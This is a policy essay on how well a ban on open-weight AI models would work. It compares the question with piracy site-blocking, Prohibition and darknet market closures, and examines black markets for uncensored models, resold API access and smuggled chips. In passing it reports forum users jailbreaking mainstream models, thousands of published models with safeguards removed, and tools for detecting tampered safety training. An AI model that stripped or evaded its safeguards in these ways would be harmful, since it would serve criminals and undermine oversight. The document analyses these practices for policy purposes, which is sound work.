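A 2009 French law created an agency, HADOPI, that sent file-sharers two warnings, after which a court could fine them or suspend their internet connection. Danaher, Smith and two colleagues compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries and found that the law raised French sales by about 25%. The increase began while the press was covering the law, more than a year before the agency sent its first warning, so the threat seems to have mattered more than any punishment. The increase was also larger for the genres that people pirated most, which makes a coincidence less likely. However, a study of similar laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue.

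Action against users could therefore change their behaviour, at least for a while, but it was expensive and unpopular. France abolished the suspensions in 2013. A government that banned possession of model weights would have to keep prosecuting individuals, or the deterrent would probably fade as it did in Sweden.

### Closing and blocking websites

Copyright holders increasingly targeted the websites instead. In January 2012 US authorities shut down Megaupload, a site that stored more than 25 petabytes of files, most of them pirated. Danaher and Smith compared countries where Megaupload had been popular with countries where it hadn't, and found that the closure raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5 to 8.5%. Another study found that cinemas earned more from big films after the closure but less from small independent ones, perhaps because piracy had helped people hear about the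 smaller films.

Two other actions did much less. In 2011 German police closed Kino.to, which only linked to films stored elsewhere. Its users moved to other pirate sites, and new sites appeared. When Dutch internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, total piracy in the Netherlands did not fall for long. Danaher and colleagues argue that Megaupload's closure did more because it took the films themselves offline, so pirates had to find and upload them again. The other two actions each removed only one way of finding films.

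British courts then ordered the six largest internet providers, with 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Danaher and colleagues tested whether blocking many sites at once worked better, using data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing.

The blocks affected every customer of these providers at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Danaher and colleagues instead compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand. If the blocks pushed people towards paid services such as Netflix, the heaviest users of the blocked sites should have changed most, and in 2014 they did. Each additional monthly visit to a blocked site before the block was associated with about 1% more use of paid services afterwards, so someone who had visited ten times a month used them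 about 11% more than they otherwise would have.

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 | 19 | 53 |
| Data | 10 groups of users | 10 groups of users | 24,620 individuals |
| Fall in visits to the blocked sites | 80–95% | 80–90% | 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Rose for BitTorrent sites | Fell for file-storage sites only | Fell |
| Visits to paid streaming services | No lasting gain | 8% higher | 7–12% higher |

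The 2012 block on The Pirate Bay made piracy less convenient. Among the heaviest users, average visits to the site fell from 231 a month to 12, while visits to other BitTorrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. These counts don't prove that piracy fell, because one visit can lead to several downloads and the later visits were counted in summer. The block did not lead to a lasting increase in the use of paid services.

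Danaher and colleagues think that blocking many sites worked better because it made piracy more work. People who lost one site usually knew another, but those who lost 19 had to find unfamiliar sites and learn to trust them, and some preferred to pay. They also considered whether the larger blocks had frightened people, but fear should have reduced visits to BitTorrent sites too, and those visits didn't fall in 2013.

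The data cover only three months after each block, so people may have returned to piracy later. They also leave out purchases, rentals and free legal services. The 2013 gain in paid streaming is less certain than the 2014 one because it comes from ten groups and is not statistically significant at the 5% level under a stricter test.

The research centre behind the study receives funding from the Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios. Danaher says the centre protects him from outside influence and guarantees his right to publish, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. The same group found in 2024 that blocking increased legal viewing, but a replication by researchers without this funding would be more reassuring.

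### How much cheap streaming contributed

Even if the British estimates are right, blocking accounts for little of the growth in legal streaming. The affected users averaged 2.4 visits a month to paid services after the 2014 blocks, so a gain of 7 to 12% means about one extra visit every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the blocks brought in 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers, while Netflix alone gained 1.9 million in the UK between 2014 and 2015.

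People who had hardly used the blocked sites also visited paid services more, going from an average of 1.5 visits a month to 2.2 over the same period, though some of that increase may be because people watch more in winter. Worldwide music revenue stopped falling around 2014 and then grew, mostly because of paid streaming, while BitTorrent still worked.

Blocking may also need a good legal service to work. The Pirate Bay block came only four months after Netflix launched in Britain, when few people subscribed. The lack of an attractive alternative may partly explain why the block didn't increase legal viewing. Danaher and colleagues emphasise the number of blocked sites, but that number and the legal alternatives both changed between 2012 and 2014, and their data can't fully separate the two effects.

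### Alcohol during Prohibition

US Prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. It banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but people could legally drink what they had bought beforehand. A ban on distributing and hosting models would be similar if it left possession legal.

Nobody recorded illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so economists estimate consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. It was still at about that level just after repeal and took roughly another decade to recover fully.

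Alcohol consumption did not jump when legal sales resumed in 1933, which suggests that Prohibition had lost much of its effect by then. However, the Depression had also left people with less money for alcohol.

Miron (1999) was more sceptical in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluding that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Drinkers may not have cared much about the price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive. He found some support in the data for a third explanation, that prices didn't rise much, perhaps because illegal suppliers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply.

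National Prohibition's effect on deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, is hard to isolate because these deaths had already declined before 1920. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared death rates across states and found that state prohibitions had made little difference. It estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10 to 20%.

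Cirrhosis deaths are an imperfect measure of drinking. They can fall soon after heavy drinkers stop, but new cases take years to develop, so death rates may understate the rebound in drinking. They are also a poor guide to moderate drinkers, who may have responded to the ban differently.

The evidence on prices also conflicts. Miron suggests that prices rose little, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by 270%. It attributes the larger rise for beer to the cost of avoiding detection, since smugglers can hide whiskey more easily than the same amount of alcohol in beer. Cato's figures come from the economist Irving Fisher, who supported Prohibition and used them to argue that it was working.

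*Did Prohibition Really Work?* defends Prohibition as a public health measure and argues that its effect on consumption per person lasted long after repeal. But it also describes a century of campaigning that had made many Americans hostile to alcohol before the ban began, and this hostility might have reduced drinking without the law.

### Closures of darknet drug markets

A darknet market is a website, reachable only through anonymising software such as Tor, where sellers offer mostly drugs and buyers pay in cryptocurrency. The FBI shut down the first big one, Silk Road, in October 2013. Police have since closed many others, and some operators have closed their own markets and stolen their customers' money, which is known as an exit scam.

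*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study 24 market closures. It reports that total trade recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three days. In the first week, about 66% of the users who moved went to the same market, usually one of the largest. Users who moved had traded a median of about $3,900, compared with $390 for those who didn't.

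Trade probably took longer than the estimated nine days to recover. ElBahrawy and colleagues used a stock traders' indicator that detects changes of direction by comparing averages over periods of up to 26 weeks. It can turn upwards before trade has returned to its old level. The data, supplied by the company Chainalysis, also leave out payments in currencies other than Bitcoin and Bitcoin addresses that the company couldn't identify.

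Studies of particular closures find longer disruption. In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed several markets and arrested 17 people in Operation Onymous. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) compared supply, demand and prices on five markets before and after the operation and found that its effect lasted less than two months. Many dealers retired, but prices didn't rise, which suggests the remaining dealers could meet demand. The paper also cites an earlier study of police raids on groups that release pirated films and software, which found no significant change in the number of active groups or released files.

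Van Buskirk, Bruno and colleagues (2017), in *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, counted sellers across 39 markets. The number fell by 627 after the police operation Onymous, with a larger drop of 910 after the operators of Evolution, the largest market, closed it in an exit scam. It then recovered at a steady rate.

Closing an online drug market can increase sales elsewhere. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, cites one study that found more trade on other markets after police closed Silk Road and its successor, and another that linked higher sales to the media coverage.

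The closure of Hydra, a Russian darknet market, did far more damage. Hydra had taken about 93% of darknet market revenue in 2022 before German and American authorities closed it that April. Average daily revenue for all markets then fell 89%, from $4.2 million to $447,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Market Revenues Sink 50% in 2022*.

| Year | Revenue of darknet markets | Reported by |
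|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.6–3.1 billion | The Record; Infosecurity Magazine |
| 2022 | $1.3–1.5 billion | The Record; Infosecurity Magazine |
| 2023 | nearly $2 billion | crypto.news |
| 2025 | nearly $2.6 billion | CybersecAsia |

Closing Hydra, the dominant market, seems to have held down darknet trade for well over a year. Revenue in 2023 was still below its level before the closure, according to crypto.news' *Darknet markets saw crypto revenues rise in 2023 despite global crackdown*. The lower figures for 2021 and 2022 come from The Record's *Darknet market revenue plummeted to $1.3 billion in 2022*, which also relies on Chainalysis. The two sets of totals may differ because they count different kinds of site, but both show a fall of about half. The 2025 figure comes from CybersecAsia and may not be strictly comparable with the others.

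Police also did lasting damage by making users distrust one another. In 2017 Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa while American authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay, whose users then moved to Hansa. *Lost in the Dream?*, a study of 220 sellers who registered on the next refuge, Dream Market, reports that few of Hansa's sellers simply moved there after Hansa closed. Some changed their usernames or encryption keys, and many started over. Chua (2021) found that the police impersonation, unlike ordinary closures, also made a good reputation more valuable to sellers, a sign that buyers had become more suspicious of strangers.

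Some buyers and sellers who meet on a dark web market no longer need it to trade with each other. *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (2021) identifies about 37,000 users who formed lasting trading relationships through these markets, worth an estimated $417 million. They kept dealing directly for months after the market where they met had closed. According to GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime, recovering from a closure was routine for buyers and sellers by the time police shut another market, Archetyp.

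### How model weights compare

The similarities depend heavily on the size of the model:

| | Films and music | Alcohol | Darknet drugs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Ingredients, production and transport | Ingredients, production and transport | Almost nothing |
| Costly equipment for users | None beyond a computer | None | None beyond a computer | None for small models if the user has a gaming computer; a server for the largest |
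| Intermediaries | Many index and storage sites; a few large internet providers | Many smugglers, brewers and illegal bars | Dozens of markets and thousands of sellers | A few large hubs and a larger number of hosts |
| Lawful substitutes | Cheap streaming | Few | Few for most drugs | Closed models and American open models |
| Size of demand | Tens of millions of people | Much of the adult population | A small part of the illegal drug trade | Many companies; fewer people who run models at home |
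| Harm one user can do | A small loss of sales | Mostly to the drinker and people nearby | Mostly to the user and people nearby | Usually none; in the worst case, many deaths |

Banning a small model would be like trying to erase a film people have already downloaded. Most users of Kimi K3.1 Pro rely on a host to run it, so banning the hosting service would be more like blocking a streaming site.

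Lawful substitutes are good for many ordinary tasks. An American company that uses a Chinese model to answer customers' questions could pay for a closed model or switch to Amazon's Ergo, but one that needs to run K3.1 Pro privately may not find an equally capable replacement. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards has even less reason to switch to a lawful service.

### When reducing use is enough

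The last row of the table matters most for judging whether a ban works. A film studio loses a little money from each pirate, so it may recover much of its loss if a ban cuts casual copying by 80%. An 80% cut in the use of a dangerous model could still leave most of the danger.

Suppose a million people use a model and five of them want to build a biological weapon with it. Each of the five has a 10% chance of succeeding. If their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one attack is

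1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A ban then makes 80% of all users give up, but only one of the five attackers. The chance of an attack becomes

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Total use has fallen by 80%, but the risk has fallen by only about a sixth. If the ban had also stopped 80% of the attackers, one would remain and the risk would be 10%. The ban's effect on ordinary users is therefore weak evidence of its effect on security unless attackers respond in the same way.

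Attackers may respond less to a ban. The darknet users who moved to another market after a closure had traded far more than those who gave up. The British blocks are partial evidence against this pattern, because the heaviest users of the blocked sites increased their use of paid services most. But those users had a lawful alternative, such as watching a similar film on Netflix. A person who wants help with an attack has none, so neither result directly measures how a terrorist or a hostile government would behave.

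MacCarthy's comparison with gun control supports the more general reply that an imperfect ban can still reduce harm. He gives no figures for gun bans, but the principle is sound. In the example above, stopping one attacker reduces the expected number of attacks from 0.5 to 0.4. If each attack would kill 10,000 people, the ban would save an expected 1,000 lives. It could then be justified despite serious drawbacks, even if many people still used the model.

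That argument is strongest for models that could help cause mass deaths, though it requires evidence that these models add to the risk. It is weaker for a model that mainly writes software or summarises documents. Cyberattacks fall between these cases. One attacker can disrupt a hospital, but a ban that reduced the number of attackers by 20% might still prevent some of the many smaller attacks. Site blocking similarly reduced some piracy without ending it.

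### Which lessons apply

The file-sharing evidence applies best to ordinary companies and hobbyists. Removing K3.1 Pro from one hub would probably send people to another, as closing Kino.to did. Ordering all large American hubs and hosts to drop it at the same time would be much more effective, especially if users had a cheap replacement. The British results may understate this effect for the largest models, because running them requires an expensive server and watching a pirated film did not.

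The success against Megaupload applies less well to open-weight models. Megaupload held 25 petabytes, about 18,000 times the size of K3.1 Pro at 4 bits per weight, and pirates had to reassemble its collection from separate films. One person with a large enough drive could restore the whole model. A printable gun file is even easier to restore, and it resembles a dangerous model more than a film does because one user can kill with it.

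Prohibition is a reason to measure a ban's effects over years rather than months, since use may fall sharply at first and then recover as illegal suppliers organise. But smugglers have to keep replacing the alcohol people drink, whereas a model can be used indefinitely, although it does become outdated. If China also stopped its developers from publishing models, old copies would gradually lose their appeal, and an American ban could become more effective over time. But if Chinese developers kept publishing, a single smuggled copy of each new model could supply everyone.

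A ban on hosting would push people towards small models, roughly as Prohibition pushed drinkers from beer to spirits. Unlike spirits, which are stronger than beer, small models are usually weaker than large ones, so this shift would reduce the danger for a time.

Hydra's closure suggests that a government can do more damage when most users depend on one intermediary. Hugging Face is similarly important to the distribution of open models in America, but other hubs wouldn't need a supply chain to replace it. Downloaders also wouldn't have to trust whoever supplied the file if the developer had published its hash. Customers of an illegal hosting service can't check who reads their prompts, so a covert police operation like the one at Hansa could frighten them much more than people who run the model themselves.

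## Black markets for models and for access to them

Some sellers already offer criminals chatbots that don't refuse requests. Others resell American models to customers in China or smuggle the chips that run models. These trades are evidence of what illegal supply costs, how good it is and who buys it, though none of them arose from a ban on open weights.

### Chatbots for criminals

*Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) reports a search of 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums up to October 2023. The search found 14 services that sold AI for crimes such as writing malware or phishing emails. The paper also reports 198 projects of the same kind on two public websites that host chatbots.

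When Lin and colleagues could directly identify the model behind a service or project, it was usually closed. Four of the paid services ran on OpenAI models, and one pointed to a version of Meta's Llama 2 without safeguards. The public projects used models from OpenAI or Anthropic, or the open model Pygmalion-13B. A ban on open weights would not have covered most of these services and projects.

Relying on closed models also made the services fragile. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had sampled still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the models they used. A developer can't shut down a service this way if the service runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

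The services' prices ranged from a one-off $5 to $199 a month, while a piece of conventional malware on the same forums cost $399. Some services wrote malicious code that ran and evaded antivirus software, but most were poor at building phishing websites. Fraud was common, and Lin and colleagues paid three sellers and received nothing. One of the three, WormGPT, took in $28,325 through two cryptocurrency addresses in under two months, probably including some from other buyers who got nothing.

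In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 discussions about AI on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025. They found that discussion of chatbots made for crime fell after early 2024. Users mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the tools helped beginners write working malware. The apparent developers of one much-publicised service admitted that anyone could get similar results from the free model it ran on.

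Forum users then tried instead to get mainstream models to ignore their safeguards. From late 2024 this became harder, and a technique that worked often lasted only days. Open models running offline didn't have that problem, but users found them slower, much less useful and expensive to run. According to Hughes and colleagues, AI made the most difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already heavily automated.

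These forums are a poor guide to the most capable criminals, who have little reason to describe their methods there. They also don't cover state-linked groups such as Vapor Panda, which used DeepSeek. The main sample ended in December 2025. Hughes and colleagues later added another that ran to 10 July 2026, before the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Those two models are better at hacking than earlier open models and may be more useful to beginners.

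Some of the largest paid services have little to do with hacking. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a role-play service with a reported 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 paid, the service would earn about $280,000 a month, or about 17 times WormGPT's average. By contrast, the researchers found only 32 listings related to models without safeguards on the three underground forums they searched.

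According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for generating child sexual abuse material. People continue to produce this material even though many countries already punish making or possessing it, probably far more harshly than they would punish violating a ban on model weights.

### Free models without safeguards

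Criminals rarely need to buy open models without safeguards, because other people publish such models for free. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 hold the altered models themselves and 8,164 hold compressed copies that are easier to run. The rest hold merged models and training data.

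The earlier study by Lin and colleagues found 11,598 models, but the two totals measure different things. The 2025 total includes ordinary base models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B, which people had downloaded more than 19 million times, presumably mostly for lawful uses. Neither total measures how many criminals use the models.

The supply of altered models is growing quickly. Before November 2025, people published about 89 original altered models a month. After a new tool automated most of the work, the rate rose to about 338 a month. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which a hosting ban would barely affect, make up 41% of the repositories.

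A ban on Chinese models alone would also leave most of this supply unaffected. 10a Labs traced 57% of the altered models to Western developers, mainly Meta, Google and Mistral, and 38% to Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new releases rose from 1% in early 2024 to about half by mid-2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. But one of the most prolific accounts took 83% of its base models from Western families, so people would still have many Western models to alter without Qwen.

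Removing one account can delete many files while leaving the models available elsewhere. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. But other accounts often hold copies of the same original models, in other formats and on other websites. In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied were on at least one of five other platforms.

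10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. This broad category covers hacking, fraud and any content that deliberately exploits the missing safeguards. All 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), an average of seven each, so most were probably little used.

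### Resold access to American models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models in China, which has created a market for access through intermediaries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in China or other places where some American models are unavailable.

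Zhang and colleagues began with papers accepted at two leading conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose public code called a commercial model. Of those, 21, or nearly a quarter, used at least one unofficial service. The study doesn't measure how many companies or ordinary people in China buy such access, because it counts only services that researchers used.

The sellers usually charge less than the developers do, but customers know little about who they are buying from. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the 17 services have closed.

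Zhang and colleagues bought access from three resellers and tested 24 of the models on sale. Eleven of them (46%) failed the identity test. Errors in the test can explain few of these failures, because in a controlled trial it wrongly flagged an honest seller only 3% of the time. Customers could get much less accurate answers as a result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers.

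The cheap access and the fraud may be connected, because a reseller that supplies GPT-5 has to pay OpenAI or obtain access some other way, while one that secretly substitutes a small open model keeps most of the customer's money.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department's directive briefly cut foreigners everywhere off from Anthropic's newest models. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Resellers couldn't have supplied either model while Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. Reselling a closed model always depends on some customer having access, but a seller of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need only one copy of the file.

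### Smuggled chips

Buyers break export law to get the chips that train and run AI models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up in 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips.

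Estimates of the total trade are much larger and very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It is unclear how much the trade has changed since then.

Server smuggling shows that well-funded buyers will pay extra and take legal risks when the best lawful alternative is much worse. It is weaker evidence about model weights, because each server is a physical object that someone has to buy, ship and install. Investigators can seize it, and the next customer needs another one. An American running a banned model could also use chips bought legally in the United States.

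### What sellers could charge for

As of early December 2026, no country is known to have banned a leading open-weight model outright. Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek's app in January 2025, but Italians could still download the company's weights. In mid-2026 the Trump administration considered stopping American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models. It backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Forecasts about a black market in banned weights, including those below, therefore rest on analogy.

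Nobody can revoke a released model. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the inevitable emergence of black market llm infrastructure* argues that this makes black markets inevitable, but free copies could keep those markets small. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who buys a copy can give it away and undercut the seller. People already share thousands of altered models for free, and many would probably continue under a ban.

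Sellers would have to charge for something that buyers can't easily copy. For the largest models, that would mainly be computing power. K3.1 Pro needs two servers with eight H200s each, which would cost about $35,000 a month at an illustrative rental price of $3 per accelerator per hour. WormGPT took in an average of about $16,000 a month at the height of its publicity, so a service of that size couldn't afford them. An illegal host that charged $100 a month would need about 350 customers to pay for its hardware, and any of them might report it.

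Black-market sellers would also offer convenience, since many people who could download a 30-billion-parameter model would rather pay for a website that works. But experienced users on underground forums already teach beginners, often for free, to build substitutes for the paid services. Legal competitors would also keep prices down. 10a Labs describes a legal company that charges $0.20 per million input tokens for an altered Western model that rarely refuses requests. Because the model is Western, a ban on Chinese models would leave the company in business.

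Trust may be the hardest thing for an illegal host to offer. A buyer wants to know that the host is running the promised model, won't disappear with the money and isn't working for the police. A legal host has a name, a contract and a reputation to lose. Most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied had no verifiable owner, and customers kept using them, so distrust would shrink the market but not close it.

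### Who would stop first

A person or company has a financial reason to keep using a banned model if

V > c + pF

Here V is the value the user gains over the best lawful model, c is the cost of access, p is the chance of detection, and F is the penalty, including lost business. The figures below are invented for illustration. They cover one year and apply where the law prohibits use as well as hosting.

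| User | V | c | p | F | c + pF | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank running K3.1 Pro on its own servers | $5 million | $1 million | 10% | $200 million | $21 million | Stops |
| Start-up using K3.1 Pro through a foreign host | $150,000 | $30,000 | 3% | $3 million | $120,000 | Continues |
| Hobbyist running a small model at home | $300 | $50 | 0.01% | $20,000 | $52 | Continues |
| Criminal group using K3.1 Pro through a foreign host | $400,000 | $50,000 | 5% | $200,000 | $60,000 | Continues |

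The bank stops using the model first, although it gains the most from it. It has auditors, regulators and thousands of employees who might report it, and it could lose far more than the model is worth. It would stop even if its chance of detection were only 3%.

If the government doubled the chance of detection for everyone, the start-up's total cost would rise to $210,000 and it would stop too. The hobbyist would stop only if enforcement became about 125 times as effective, which would require searches of private computers that few governments would attempt.

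In this example, the criminal group wouldn't stop even if the police were certain to catch it using the model, because its total cost would be only $250,000. The penalty in the table, F, covers only the punishment the ban adds, since the group already risks prison for its attacks. If investigators who caught the group using K3.1 Pro also uncovered those attacks, F might be $10 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the cost would then be $550,000 and the group would have reason to stop. A ban would therefore deter criminals mainly when it helped the police solve other crimes.

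V is as important as the penalties. If Amazon released a model that was almost as good as K3.1 Pro, the start-up's V might fall to $100,000, and the start-up would switch to Amazon's model without extra enforcement. The criminal group's V would fall much less if the new model refused to help with attacks. For beginners, V may already be close to zero, judging by the forum users who found criminal chatbots of little use.

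Fraud also reduces V. Suppose an illegal host has a 46% chance of supplying a model no better than the start-up's lawful alternative, roughly the rate at which the resold models failed the identity test. The start-up's expected gain then falls from $150,000 to $81,000, which is enough to make it stop. This assumes the start-up can't tell the difference, but a competent one often could.

A hosting ban could price the hobbyist out of using K3.1 Pro without anyone having to look for him. He can't run the model at home, and an illegal host that charged $100 a month would cost him $1,200 a year for a benefit worth a few hundred dollars. This would work only if foreign hosts didn't sell him the same model at the normal price.

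The inequality leaves out people who obey the law because it is the law, so it probably overstates how many would continue. It also treats a 10% risk of losing $200 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $20 million. Most banks would pay a lot to avoid that risk, which makes them even more likely to stop.

### Would a ban push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering supervised alternatives moves the risk instead of reducing it. He expects some users to turn to unofficial tools and others to foreign clouds or to providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI, even if the law looked stricter.

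He supports this partly with the smuggled chips and partly with a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner. Of the 302 cybersecurity leaders surveyed, 69% suspected or had evidence that their employees used prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that some employees break such prohibitions, but a leader could answer yes because of a single employee, so it is weak evidence of how much use remained. Similarly, the smuggled chips show that some buyers evaded the controls, but not that China got as many chips as it would have bought legally.

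Neither example shows that a restriction increased total risk. Suppose 100 companies use a Chinese model through American hosts. After a ban, 80 switch to lawful models and 20 move to foreign hosts or hide their use. If the 80 no longer pose any risk, total risk rises only if the other 20 become, on average, more than five times as risky as before. If lawful models carry half the original risk, the threshold falls to three times.

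How much riskier hidden use is depends on the danger. Confidential data could be at many times greater risk if users moved from an American host to Moonshot's own service, but changing servers would have little effect on the risk that the model writes insecure code. Authorities would also lose less information than Gomes suggests, because they can't see much of what runs on American clouds now.

A ban wouldn't increase the risk from users who were already hidden from American regulators, such as a criminal group that runs DeepSeek abroad. The displacement argument is therefore strongest for ordinary companies that would break or avoid the law, and the worked example suggests that these would mostly be small.

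MacCarthy replies that ordinary companies would find an underground model as unattractive as stolen credit cards. The evidence on resellers supports him on quality and reliability, though their services were also cheaper than the official ones. It doesn't fully support him on demand, since nearly a quarter of the conference projects used these services anyway. A researcher who wants GPT-5 in order to finish a paper probably doesn't think of himself as dealing in stolen goods, and an engineer using Kimi might not either.

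*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, says policymakers should ask whether restricting access controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. Making access harder can still be worthwhile. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated attackers. Inconvenience would deter many of those users but few of the attackers.

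Gomes's claim also depends on what alternatives a ban leaves. He accepts that subsidised access to supervised cloud services would keep more users where someone can audit them. He worries most about a ban that leaves no alternatives. An American ban on Chinese models would still leave Ergo and the closed models available. A ban on all open-weight models would come much closer to leaving none, especially for countries that can't train their own.

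### Tampered copies, missed updates and lost research

People who kept using a banned model would have more trouble telling whether someone had tampered with it. A published hash would let them check an exact copy of K3.1 Pro, but not a compressed one. Users of the 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face already have to trust whoever made them, but they can see the account's history and other users' complaints, which might not be available for an anonymous download.

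Tests for tampering are still immature. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examines whether a model's internal activity reveals that someone has altered its safety training. Two of the altered models were supposedly made with the same technique, but their internal activity differed, so a test designed around one could miss the other. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters. A test for missing safeguards also might not find other changes, such as a hidden instruction to write insecure code.

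Missed updates would cause problems more slowly. Open models don't update themselves, and according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is no guarantee that companies using old versions will adopt the improved ones that developers publish. A ban would give those companies another reason not to, because each new download would be another offence. Someone who kept an old DeepSeek model could miss later versions that are better at resisting hidden instructions in emails and web pages. Users could still fix security flaws in the software that runs the model, because that software would probably remain legal.

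Restrictions can also damage research. Of the 187 papers that used unofficial services, 116 had passed peer review. Some may report results for GPT-5 that came from another model. Zhang and colleagues found that the resellers' models could look either safer or more dangerous than the real ones. Other scientists can't reliably repeat or correct such work.

Researchers would also find it harder to track misuse. 10a Labs could count altered models and identify the busiest accounts because people published the files openly and usually named the original model. If those people moved to private groups, nobody could easily repeat the count. Exempting researchers from the ban would let them keep studying the models themselves, but it would not bring back the public pages 10a Labs relied on.

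## What lawful users would lose

Most American users of Chinese open-weight models would probably obey a ban, so they would bear most of the losses from it. How much they would lose depends on how many of them there are and how easily they could switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees concluded that American use is widespread but hard to track, because a company can download the weights without dealing with the developer.

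Their broadest figure is that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the leading model hub, over the preceding year. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* gives the same figure but cautions that downloads alone don't translate into products or revenue.

### What three companies told Congress

Airbnb uses one customised Qwen model to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how much they use the models.

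DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It counted a family once computing and operating costs reached $5,000, so its total spending could be as low as $125,000, which is small for a company of its size. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that its leaders plan to keep the most sensitive work with a US provider and send routine analytics to Chinese models.

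Anysphere depends more heavily on a Chinese model because it sells a product built on one. It launched its Composer 2 coding model on 19 March 2026, and within a day a developer found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the program's traffic, according to Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*. Until then, customers could not easily tell that Composer 2 was derived from a Chinese model.

The committees called the three companies illustrative, so their experience says little about the average American business.

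### Surveys and OpenRouter

The 22 July letter from Y Combinator and other small companies cites a survey of founders in the accelerator's network. Nearly half of respondents used open-weight models to power their products. This result covers all open-weight models, not only Chinese ones. The Atlantic Council article reporting it doesn't say how many founders responded or how Y Combinator selected them, and founders who use open models may have been more likely to respond.

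An older survey, *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025), found even wider use, with 70% of teams using open-source models in some capacity. That share would include teams that only tried a model for a minor task as well as teams that couldn't operate without one.

Customers on OpenRouter, where switching models is easy, increasingly choose open-weight models. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the platform fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. The directive that took two Anthropic models offline can't explain most of that fall, because it came on June 12, near the end of the period. Ten days earlier, Tunguz (2026) reported in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models had overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. He put their share at 69.1% of tokens in one week, counting only traffic to named models.

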